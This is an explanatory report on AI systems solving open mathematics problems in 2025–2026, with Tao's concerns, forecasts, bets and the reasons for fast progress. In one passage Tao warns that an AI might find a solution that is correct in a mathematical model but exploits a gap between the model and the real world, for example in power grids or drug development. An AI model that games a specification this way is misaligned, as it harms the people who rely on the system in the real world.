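Tao thinks AI companies have put enormous effort into mathematics because it suits machine learning so well. Proofs are objectively right or wrong, they require no physical experiments, and there is a huge digital literature to train on. The result is "proof abundance," in which people with no special expertise can increasingly get solutions to open problems from a model, so a solution no longer shows that anyone has learned much. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* quotes Tao's conclusion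 that pursuing solutions alone is now "actively harmful to the long-term health of mathematics." He adds that most problems at the frontier remain unsolved even after massive spending on computing.

At the International Congress of Mathematicians in July, Tao described the stages a mathematical result should go through. According to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), AI is good at the first stage, finding and verifying a proof. Someone must then explain the proof, and other mathematicians must find it valuable enough to use. In the last stage, the result enters the textbooks. Tao thinks the most valuable applications come only then, because engineers and physicists look for mathematics in textbooks and rarely in recent journal articles. AI also owes much of its success to the definitions and theories that mathematicians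 have refined in this way over centuries.

Lack of understanding could be dangerous outside mathematics. At the University of California, Los Angeles, on October 16, Tao gave power grids, air traffic control, drug development and chip design as examples. ITHome's *陶哲轩警告：人类把思考交给 AI，危险可能很快到来* reports that he worries AI will find a solution that is correct in a mathematical model but exploits a gap between the model and the real world. Lean, which can check proofs in pure mathematics, cannot tell whether a model of a power grid left something out.

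Tao wants mathematicians to keep using AI. By "Math 2.0" he means research in which AI supports human understanding, for instance by summarizing existing arguments. AI might also allow a new kind of experiment. Tao told a Harvard audience in November that mathematicians have so far been like doctors limited to case studies, according to FAS Current's *In a dark moment for mathematics* (2026). With AI they could try one method on a thousand problems and see where it works, which would otherwise take "a thousand grad students."

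### Choosing questions and building theories

FrontierMath, First Proof and the Erdős runs all gave the models questions to answer, so none of them tested whether a model could come up with a good one. Models can also misjudge the purpose of a question they are given. When Aletheia tried 700 Erdős problems, 50 of its 63 technically correct solutions answered a question Erdős had not meant to ask.

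Claude's August result on the zeros of the zeta function is better evidence that it can choose research problems, because it found that one itself. But number theorists had spent decades raising the proven share of zeros on the critical line, so Claude picked an established question rather than posing a new one.

The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero* reports Tao's view that people can now generate thousands of theories for a single scientific problem, and that the bottleneck has moved to evaluating them. The history of astronomy shows how hard evaluation can be. In Patel's March 2026 interview, *Terence Tao*, Tao describes how Johannes Kepler tried to explain the spacing of the planets. Six planets were known, with five gaps between them, and there are exactly five regular solids, such as the cube. Kepler thought the solids fitted between the planets'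 spheres, a theory he found beautiful but which was wrong. Nicolaus Copernicus was right to put the Sun at the center, but his circular orbits predicted the planets' positions less accurately than Ptolemy's older Earth-centered system, so a program that scored theories by their predictions would have ranked Ptolemy's higher.

It can take many years to learn whether a mathematical theory is valuable. Évariste Galois wrote his main paper on polynomial equations around 1830, and nobody published it until 1846, although its ideas are now basic to algebra. This delay is a serious problem for training AI, which improves fastest when a program can grade each attempt immediately. Lean can check a proof in minutes or hours, but mathematicians may need to use a new definition for years before they can tell whether it is good.

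The claim that AI is bad at building theory rests mostly on the judgment of experienced mathematicians such as Litt, not on experiments. Their judgment deserves weight, but it cannot show how quickly the models are improving. Projects that aim to produce conjectures may provide better evidence. One is an alliance of eight Chinese institutions that launched on October 11 and plans to develop AI models for generating conjectures and formalizing proofs.

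### The search for high-rank elliptic curves

A recent contest over elliptic curves illustrates AI's limits more concretely. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to a certain kind of cubic equation, such as y² = x³ − 2. Number theorists study its rational solutions, in which x and y are both whole numbers or fractions. One is (3, 5), because 25 = 27 − 2. The line that touches the curve at (3, 5) crosses it again at (1.29, 0.383), which is also a rational solution. Drawing more lines through known solutions, and reflecting points across the horizontal axis, gives infinitely many others.

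On this curve, every rational solution comes from (3, 5) in this way. The rank of a curve is roughly the number of independent starting solutions needed to produce all the rest, so this curve has rank 1. The curve y² = x³ + 1 has only five rational solutions, so its rank is 0. High ranks are very rare, and nobody knows whether there is a largest possible rank.

*Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that AI-assisted searches raised the record rank of an elliptic curve from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November 2026. The record is a minimum because exhibiting 32 independent solutions is much easier than proving that there isn't a 33rd. The searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006.

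Finding such curves suits AI well because a computer can check every candidate. AI helped people take Elkies's method further than they had in twenty years, but the searches did not produce a better method, and no list of examples can show that ranks have a limit. The contest shows that a record can improve quickly without progress on the main question. AI did find new methods for some other problems in the same year, so it would be wrong to generalize too far from this case.

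### How well people understand AI proofs

Mathematicians have understood some AI proofs quickly. They explained the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture within days, and soon applied the ideas behind the unit distance disproof and the proof of problem 1196 to other questions. In each case the AI proof depended on one main idea, which specialists could extract once they knew where to look.

At the other extreme, nobody, not even Alpöge, fully understood the proof of the Riemann hypothesis when Lean users certified it in November. Two weeks later, attempts to explain and shorten it had barely begun, though that is very little time for a proof that draws on so much advanced theory.

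The length of the Riemann proof, 17 million lines of Lean, is a poor guide to how hard it will be to understand, because a formal proof spells out every step whether or not people already know the argument. In September, according to The Indian Express, Anthropic said that Claude had formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days and 13 million lines. That proof was a simplified version of one that Andrew Wiles found in the 1990s and that number theorists have studied ever since. The Riemann proof, however, lacks a written account of its main ideas.

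A manuscript in ordinary prose does not always fill this gap. A preprint on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result argues that the Lean proof does not match the argument in the manuscript. If so, a mathematician who studied the manuscript would learn an argument that Lean had not checked.

Even a readable proof can leave out much of what a person would have learned by finding it. According to The Decoder, Tao argues that although human researchers produce proofs slowly, they become experts, find new directions and record instructive dead ends along the way. Publishing AI systems' reasoning could preserve some of this, but OpenAI released its agents' reasoning for only ten of the problems in its October collection.

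### Replies to the letter

Gowers agreed with the medalists that mathematics faces a crisis, and with much of what they wrote, but he did not sign it. He argues that some mathematicians solve problems mainly in order to understand, while others seek understanding mainly in order to solve problems. He counts himself among the many who do not put understanding first, and he did not want to tell them that their mathematical temperament was wrong. OpenAI has given Gowers early and free access to models but has never paid him. His research group was trying to build theorem-proving programs from insights into how people think, and the success of language models has removed one of the group's main motivations.

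His view also points to a difficulty with treating theory as the higher goal, because mathematicians have often judged a theory by the problems it solves. Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, was a triumph for the modern theory of elliptic curves. The medalists assume in their comparison with landmarks that solving a famous problem was a good sign of deeper understanding. If AI makes solutions easy to produce, mathematicians will need another way to tell a deep theory from one that is merely elaborate.

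Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind makes a different objection in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He writes that what mathematicians count as understanding has changed before, and that they already rely on theorems they have not fully digested. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry, took decades and runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. But the people who produced that proof could each explain their part, while at first no person could explain the parts of the Riemann proof that Claude worked out.

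The other response, by M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding is the point but criticizes the medalists for not criticizing their own profession. Universities spent decades rewarding researchers for the number of papers they published, so he finds it odd to blame machines for becoming efficient at producing papers. He also asks why anyone should expect AI to become extremely good at proving theorems yet remain fundamentally limited in other ways.

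Past predictions support his doubt. In *Grant Sanderson*, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel recalls that three years earlier he asked Sanderson whether an AI system that could win olympiad gold would be able to do anything a person can. Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, correctly replied that gold would be one more benchmark. Expectations about research have often been too low. Willison (2025) quotes Litt as writing after the 2025 olympiad that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon. The proof came 16 months later, though a mathematician guided the work. In March 2025 Litt had bet, at three to one, that by 2030 AI would not be able to write papers on its own as good as the best few of 2025, at a cost comparable to that of human experts. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) reports that by February 2026 he expected to lose.

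These failed predictions are a good reason not to assume that AI will stay weak at theory, but they are not evidence that it is already strong. In 2025, Litt listed long-term planning, consistency and unclear rewards among the obstacles to AI doing research. Runs lasting days have since shown progress on the first two, but the quality of a theory is still as hard to score as it was then. Thurston was already distinguishing theorems from understanding in 1994, so mathematicians did not invent the distinction to protect themselves from AI.

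The reply's strongest point is that machine proofs can give people ideas, since the proofs of problem 1196 and the unit distance result already have. Those ideas, though, began as steps toward answering questions that people had posed. The Riemann proof's link between Stepanov's method and automorphic forms may be closer to a new theory, but Alpöge supplied part of that link, and too few people have studied it to judge.

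The medalists' warning about fertile ground is also hard to assess so far. The unit distance result opened new work for people within days. But Vamsi Pritham Pingali of the Indian Institute of Science told The Indian Express that OpenAI's model had "solved entire research programmes" and left young researchers little time to adapt. Thurston's experience with foliations suggests that people may abandon a subject even when plenty of good questions remain. Any such effect on today's students will take years to measure, because AI began settling major problems only in May 2026 and a doctorate usually takes at least three years.

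## How long did it take to get from olympiad gold to major theorems, and who foresaw it?

OpenAI announced its gold-medal score on July 19, 2025. Levent Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis 16 months and a day later. Several earlier results could also count as the endpoint, and most people who predicted a date for any of these results guessed too late.

### Possible finishing lines

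| Finishing line | First result to reach it | Date | Months after gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker version of a minor open problem | Erdős problem 124 | Late November 2025 | 4 |
| Minor open problem, solved by AI alone | Erdős problem 728 | January 6, 2026 | 6 |
| Open problem that specialists had tried | Erdős problem 1196 | April 13, 2026 | 9 |
| Result fit for a leading journal | Unit distance disproof | May 20, 2026 | 10 |
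| Millennium problem, as officially worded | Navier–Stokes with a force | September 8, 2026 | 14 |
| Nine of ten unpublished research results | First Proof, third round | October 14, 2026 | 15 |
| Millennium problem, with a proof that outsiders have fully checked | Riemann hypothesis | November 20, 2026 | 16 |
| Most of a preselected set of hard open problems | None yet | – | More than 16 |

Problem 124 is a doubtful starting point for AI's research mathematics. UDN's *AI首次獨立破解30年數學懸案！* (2025) reports that Harmonic's Aristotle proved a weaker version of the problem in Lean without help, but Thomas Bloom found the proof short and fairly easy, and thought it might have been in the training data.

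The date for a Millennium problem depends on what counts as solving one. Under the Clay Institute's wording, it is September 8, although OpenAI's formal statement is disputed. If the equations must have no outside force, it is November 20, when Buckmaster and Alpöge posted their proof, though outsiders had not checked it by late November. The Riemann proof appeared the same day and has neither problem. If only the institute's own verdict counts, the date will be no earlier than the end of 2028, because the institute waits two years after publication. Reynolds, in *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, notes that the institute took seven years to recognize the proof of the Poincaré conjecture.

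AI went from olympiad silver to gold in just under a year, gaining seven points, the value of one problem. The contest takes place once a year, so the gap could hardly have been shorter. The unit distance disproof came ten months after gold, and Alpöge posted the Jacobian counterexample exactly a year after gold. The pace then increased. AI went from problem 728, a question few people had studied, to the Riemann hypothesis in only ten and a half months.

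### Best results, typical results and unreleased models

Most rows of the table give the date of AI's best result so far, and its typical performance was much worse. Epoch AI announced Bloom's 68 conjectures as a test on September 1, and by October 29 AI and people together had solved only a quarter of them. No living mathematician could solve most of those conjectures either, so First Proof is a fairer test of reliability on research questions. The best score on First Proof rose from six out of ten in June to nine in October.

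The interval also depends on which models one counts. The 2025 gold medals went to models that the public could not use. In January 2026 a commenter on a forecasting site complained that these models were still unavailable, while the mathematician Daniel Litt said that essentially every leading model had reached gold on the 2025 problems. If public models reached gold only around the turn of the year, they did so at about the same time as they solved their first minor open problem. But no public model has produced anything like the Riemann proof. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* describes the Claude model that Alpöge used as still unreleased in December.

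AI had gained each ability by the date given here, and possibly earlier, because a model cannot solve a problem until somebody tries it on that problem. GPT-5.4 Pro, for instance, was already available when Liam Price thought of trying it on problem 1196.

### Forecasts by mathematicians and Epoch AI

In 2000, Timothy Gowers imagined a golden age in which computers would do the routine work and leave mathematicians the deeper ideas. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* quotes his warning that "such a golden age, if it occurs, is unlikely to last for long." He expected computers to become so good at proving theorems "during the next century" that they would completely revolutionize research. In April 2026, a team at Carnegie Mellon University wrote that the golden age was now beginning. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture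 came a month later. By the summer, GPT-5.6 Pro had twice solved, on the first attempt, a problem on which Gowers had spent considerable time. He seems to have been right about the direction, but his forecast covered a whole century, so it was little guide to the timing.

Terence Tao predicted in 2023 that AI would be a reliable coauthor by 2026, and The Decoder judges that he was right. In December 2025 he made a bolder forecast in Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, saying that "in the next few years" AI would "sweep through the literature," with "thousands of conjectures suddenly being solved." He added that "a few of them may actually be quite high-profile ones." OpenAI's October 2026 release contained hundreds of results rather than thousands, and many lacked a formal check, but Tao's forecast still described the events of 2026 better than any other here.

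In the same article, Kevin Buzzard said that mathematicians had never learned anything interesting from these systems that they didn't already know. That was a fair description of 2025. *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in July 2026, the Jacobian counterexample was all that Buzzard's colleagues at Imperial College could talk about over lunch.

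On October 17, 2025, Epoch AI repeated a projection from its report on AI in 2030, with a score of 70 percent on Tiers 1 to 3 of FrontierMath "arriving in the first half of next year." The best single run at the time had scored 29 percent. Claude Fable 5 scored 87 percent in June 2026, so the projection was right. However, Epoch AI had corrected many faulty problems by then, and GPT-5.4 Pro had scored only 50 percent on the old version that spring.

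Bettors did worse on Tier 4. In May 2026, Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, a market that uses play money, had these odds for the best score by the end of the year:

| Best score | Odds |
|---|---|
| Below 50% | 12% |
| 50–60% | 15% |
| 60–70% | 30% |
| 70–80% | 27% |
| 80–90% | 12% |
| 90% or more | 4% |

Astra scored 98 percent in September. The bettors' mistake is partly excusable, because nobody had yet told them how many of the problems contained errors. A score above 90 percent may have been impossible before the June corrections.

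Litt gave his view in January 2026 in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, where "jagged" means strong at some tasks and weak at others that seem similar. He put AI's ability at "about the level of a contest problem" and thought the models were not very good at algebraic geometry or number theory. He thought the main obstacle was the length of the work: "No task that takes a human six months can the models do." He would not be surprised to see high-quality mathematics once the models could handle software projects of that length.

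Litt's estimate of the level was outdated within four months, and by November AI had settled famous questions in both of the fields he named. He had begun to revise his view by February, when, according to Marginal Revolution, he wrote that he had not been "correctly calibrated as to the capabilities of existing models." The prediction in the title has held up better. In September, Astra solved nearly all of Tier 4 but hardly any of Bloom's conjectures.

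Martin Hairer was more reassuring. When a high school student wrote to him, afraid that AI would make mathematicians useless, he answered that mathematics was "actually quite 'safe'" because he had seen no plausible example of a language model producing "a genuinely new idea and/or concept." The Indian Express' *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026) published the exchange that February. Mathematicians still disagree about whether any model has invented a new concept. But Hairer's reassurance looked weak by September. Models had by then done a great deal without new concepts, and 25 Fields medalists warned that month of serious harm to the field.

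### Odds on the Millennium problems

Group forecasts were even further off. Between August 18 and September 15, 2025, just after the olympiad, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP, 2025) asked 277 experts and 58 superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of prediction) to estimate the chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially help to solve one. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reports the experts' median for 2040, and Reynolds gives the medians for 2030.

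Other odds come from the Manifold markets *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* and *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* The forecasting site Metaculus also has odds, on the pages *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) and *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024).

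| Date | Source | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Manifold | AI solves a Millennium problem | 31% by the end of 2029 |
| August–September 2025 | LEAP experts | AI solves one or substantially helps | 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| November 2025 | Metaculus | Anyone solves the next one | September 2031 |
| November 2025 | Metaculus | Anyone proves or disproves the Riemann hypothesis | December 2059 |
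| February 2026 | Manifold | No published proof of the Riemann hypothesis by 2028 | 75% |
| June 2026 | Metaculus | AI solves a Millennium problem independently, in a reviewed journal | December 2035 |

Some of these forecasts could still turn out to be correct as worded. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster on the LEAP panel, gave only a 2 percent chance for 2027 because he knew the Clay Institute's rules require a two-year wait. He will be right about the institute's verdict even though the proofs came in 2026. The last Metaculus question also remains open, since no journal has published such a proof. Its median had moved six months later since November 2025, despite the unit distance disproof during that time, but only about 20 people had answered.

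Even in the final weeks, few people saw the Riemann proof coming. In August, Scientific American described the problem as "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago." In October, Tao said it needed "something beyond current AI… maybe 2050," as quoted in Mowshowitz's account of the proof. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* adds that he expected people and AI to work together, which is how the proof came about. The Metaculus forecast just before the announcement was 2035. When the forecaster Peter Wildeford consulted a Claude model, it put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05 percent.

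Some of the closest guesses came from people with a commercial interest in AI. At the start of 2025, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis said that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem, and later press reports suggested that he meant Navier–Stokes. OpenAI solved one first, after about 20 months. Mayland's own forecast for 2030 was 40 percent, twice the panel's, mainly because he gave Hassabis's remark a lot of weight. The founders of Harmonic guessed 2026 for Navier–Stokes and 2029 for the Riemann hypothesis, according to an interview transcript in *An AI-human collaboration may solve a Millennium Prize mathematics problem by 2028*. Outsiders had good reason to discount such statements, because AI executives often make optimistic predictions that fail.

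A correct prediction can also be luck. On July 20, 2026, the X user Myk posted a story in which the Riemann hypothesis is solved on November 21, the day the Lean community certified the actual proof. In the same story, somebody overturns Gödel's theorems the following February.

### Two recorded bets

On December 21, 2024, Matt Schwartz bet Litt at even odds that the Riemann hypothesis would be proved by the end of 2026. Schwartz won $200 about six weeks before the deadline. Mowshowitz points out that Litt could easily have hedged at those odds, since almost everyone else thought a proof so soon was very unlikely.

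Litt's 2025 bet with Tamay Besiroglu about AI-written papers is still open. *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025) specifies that the papers must be in number theory, match the standard of the *Annals of Mathematics*, and be produced without detailed mathematical guidance and with at most $100,000 of computing each. Litt is the judge. In April 2026, Manifold users put Besiroglu's chances at 63 percent.

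Litt commented that if AI proved the Riemann hypothesis autonomously, people should expect Besiroglu to win the bet. The November proof does not meet that condition because Alpöge guided it. The unit distance disproof was autonomous, and Gowers thought it good enough for the *Annals*, but it uses methods from number theory to answer a question in geometry. Claude's August result on the zeros of the zeta function comes closer because it is number theory and the person running the model gave almost no mathematical help. The bet also requires AI to do this repeatedly.

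### Why progress was so fast

Of the usual explanations, longer reasoning has the most direct evidence, because researchers have run the same models with different budgets. Astra solved more of Bloom's conjectures when it had further attempts, many with larger budgets. OpenAI's ten August results cost only about $2,000, which left room to "push test-time compute much further," according to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Scientific Capabilities* (2026). Test-time compute is the computing a model uses while it works on an answer. Astra had failed on the Millennium problems, but The Decoder reported that Noam Brown of OpenAI believed more computing could change this. OpenAI then spent several million dollars on Navier–Stokes and solved it in September.

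More computing helps a weak model much less. Repeated runs of GPT-5 on FrontierMath, for example, soon brought diminishing returns. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI illustrates the difficulty with a solution that takes ten steps. If the model gets each step right half the time, it succeeds in one attempt out of 1,024 on average and needs about 700 attempts for an even chance of a success. If it gets each step right 90 percent of the time, it succeeds in about one attempt out of three.

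This may be why progress looked so sudden. A moderate gain in reliability at each step can turn a nearly hopeless problem into one that a model solves regularly, especially when the proof is long. But this is only an illustration, since real proofs do not divide into equally difficult steps and models can go back and correct mistakes.

The evidence that training on checkable proofs caused the rapid progress is indirect. A computer can grade millions of Lean proofs or numerical answers, so a model can learn from its own attempts. DeepMind, for example, trained its 2025 gold-medal system on extra theorem-proving data. Epoch AI's comparisons suggest that training choices matter. Relative to their general ability, Claude models had long been better at software engineering and worse at mathematics. In September 2026, Astra set a record on Epoch AI's mathematics index but trailed Claude Fable 5.1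 on the software index. Testing this properly would require training otherwise identical models with and without checkable proofs, which outsiders cannot do.

Large teams of agents arrived too late to explain the early results. A single model proved problem 1196, and another disproved the unit distance conjecture. In *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines* (Marcus), the computer scientist Cal Newport said the real technical news of the May result was that a model had reached it by reasoning alone, without the elaborate software that earlier systems needed. Teams may have mattered more from August on, first for the zeta function and then for Navier–Stokes. Nobody has published a comparison between a team and a single agent given the same total computing, so the benefit of dividing the work is unknown.

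Broad recall helped with some proofs. Bloom attributed the unit distance result to "superhuman levels of patience with familiarity with a vast array of technical machinery." After the August results, he said that the system drew on more than a century of accumulated theory. But recall alone cannot explain why progress came in 2026, because GPT-5 could already match an Erdős question to a theorem from another field in October 2025, when it was finding published solutions but not yet producing new ones.

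In an interview with Grant Sanderson, Patel suggests there may be an "overhang" of results that follow from combining existing papers but that nobody has worked out yet. Nobody knows how large it is. If the overhang explains most of the progress in 2026, progress should slow as AI uses up the easiest combinations, but the problems AI solved got harder between May and November.
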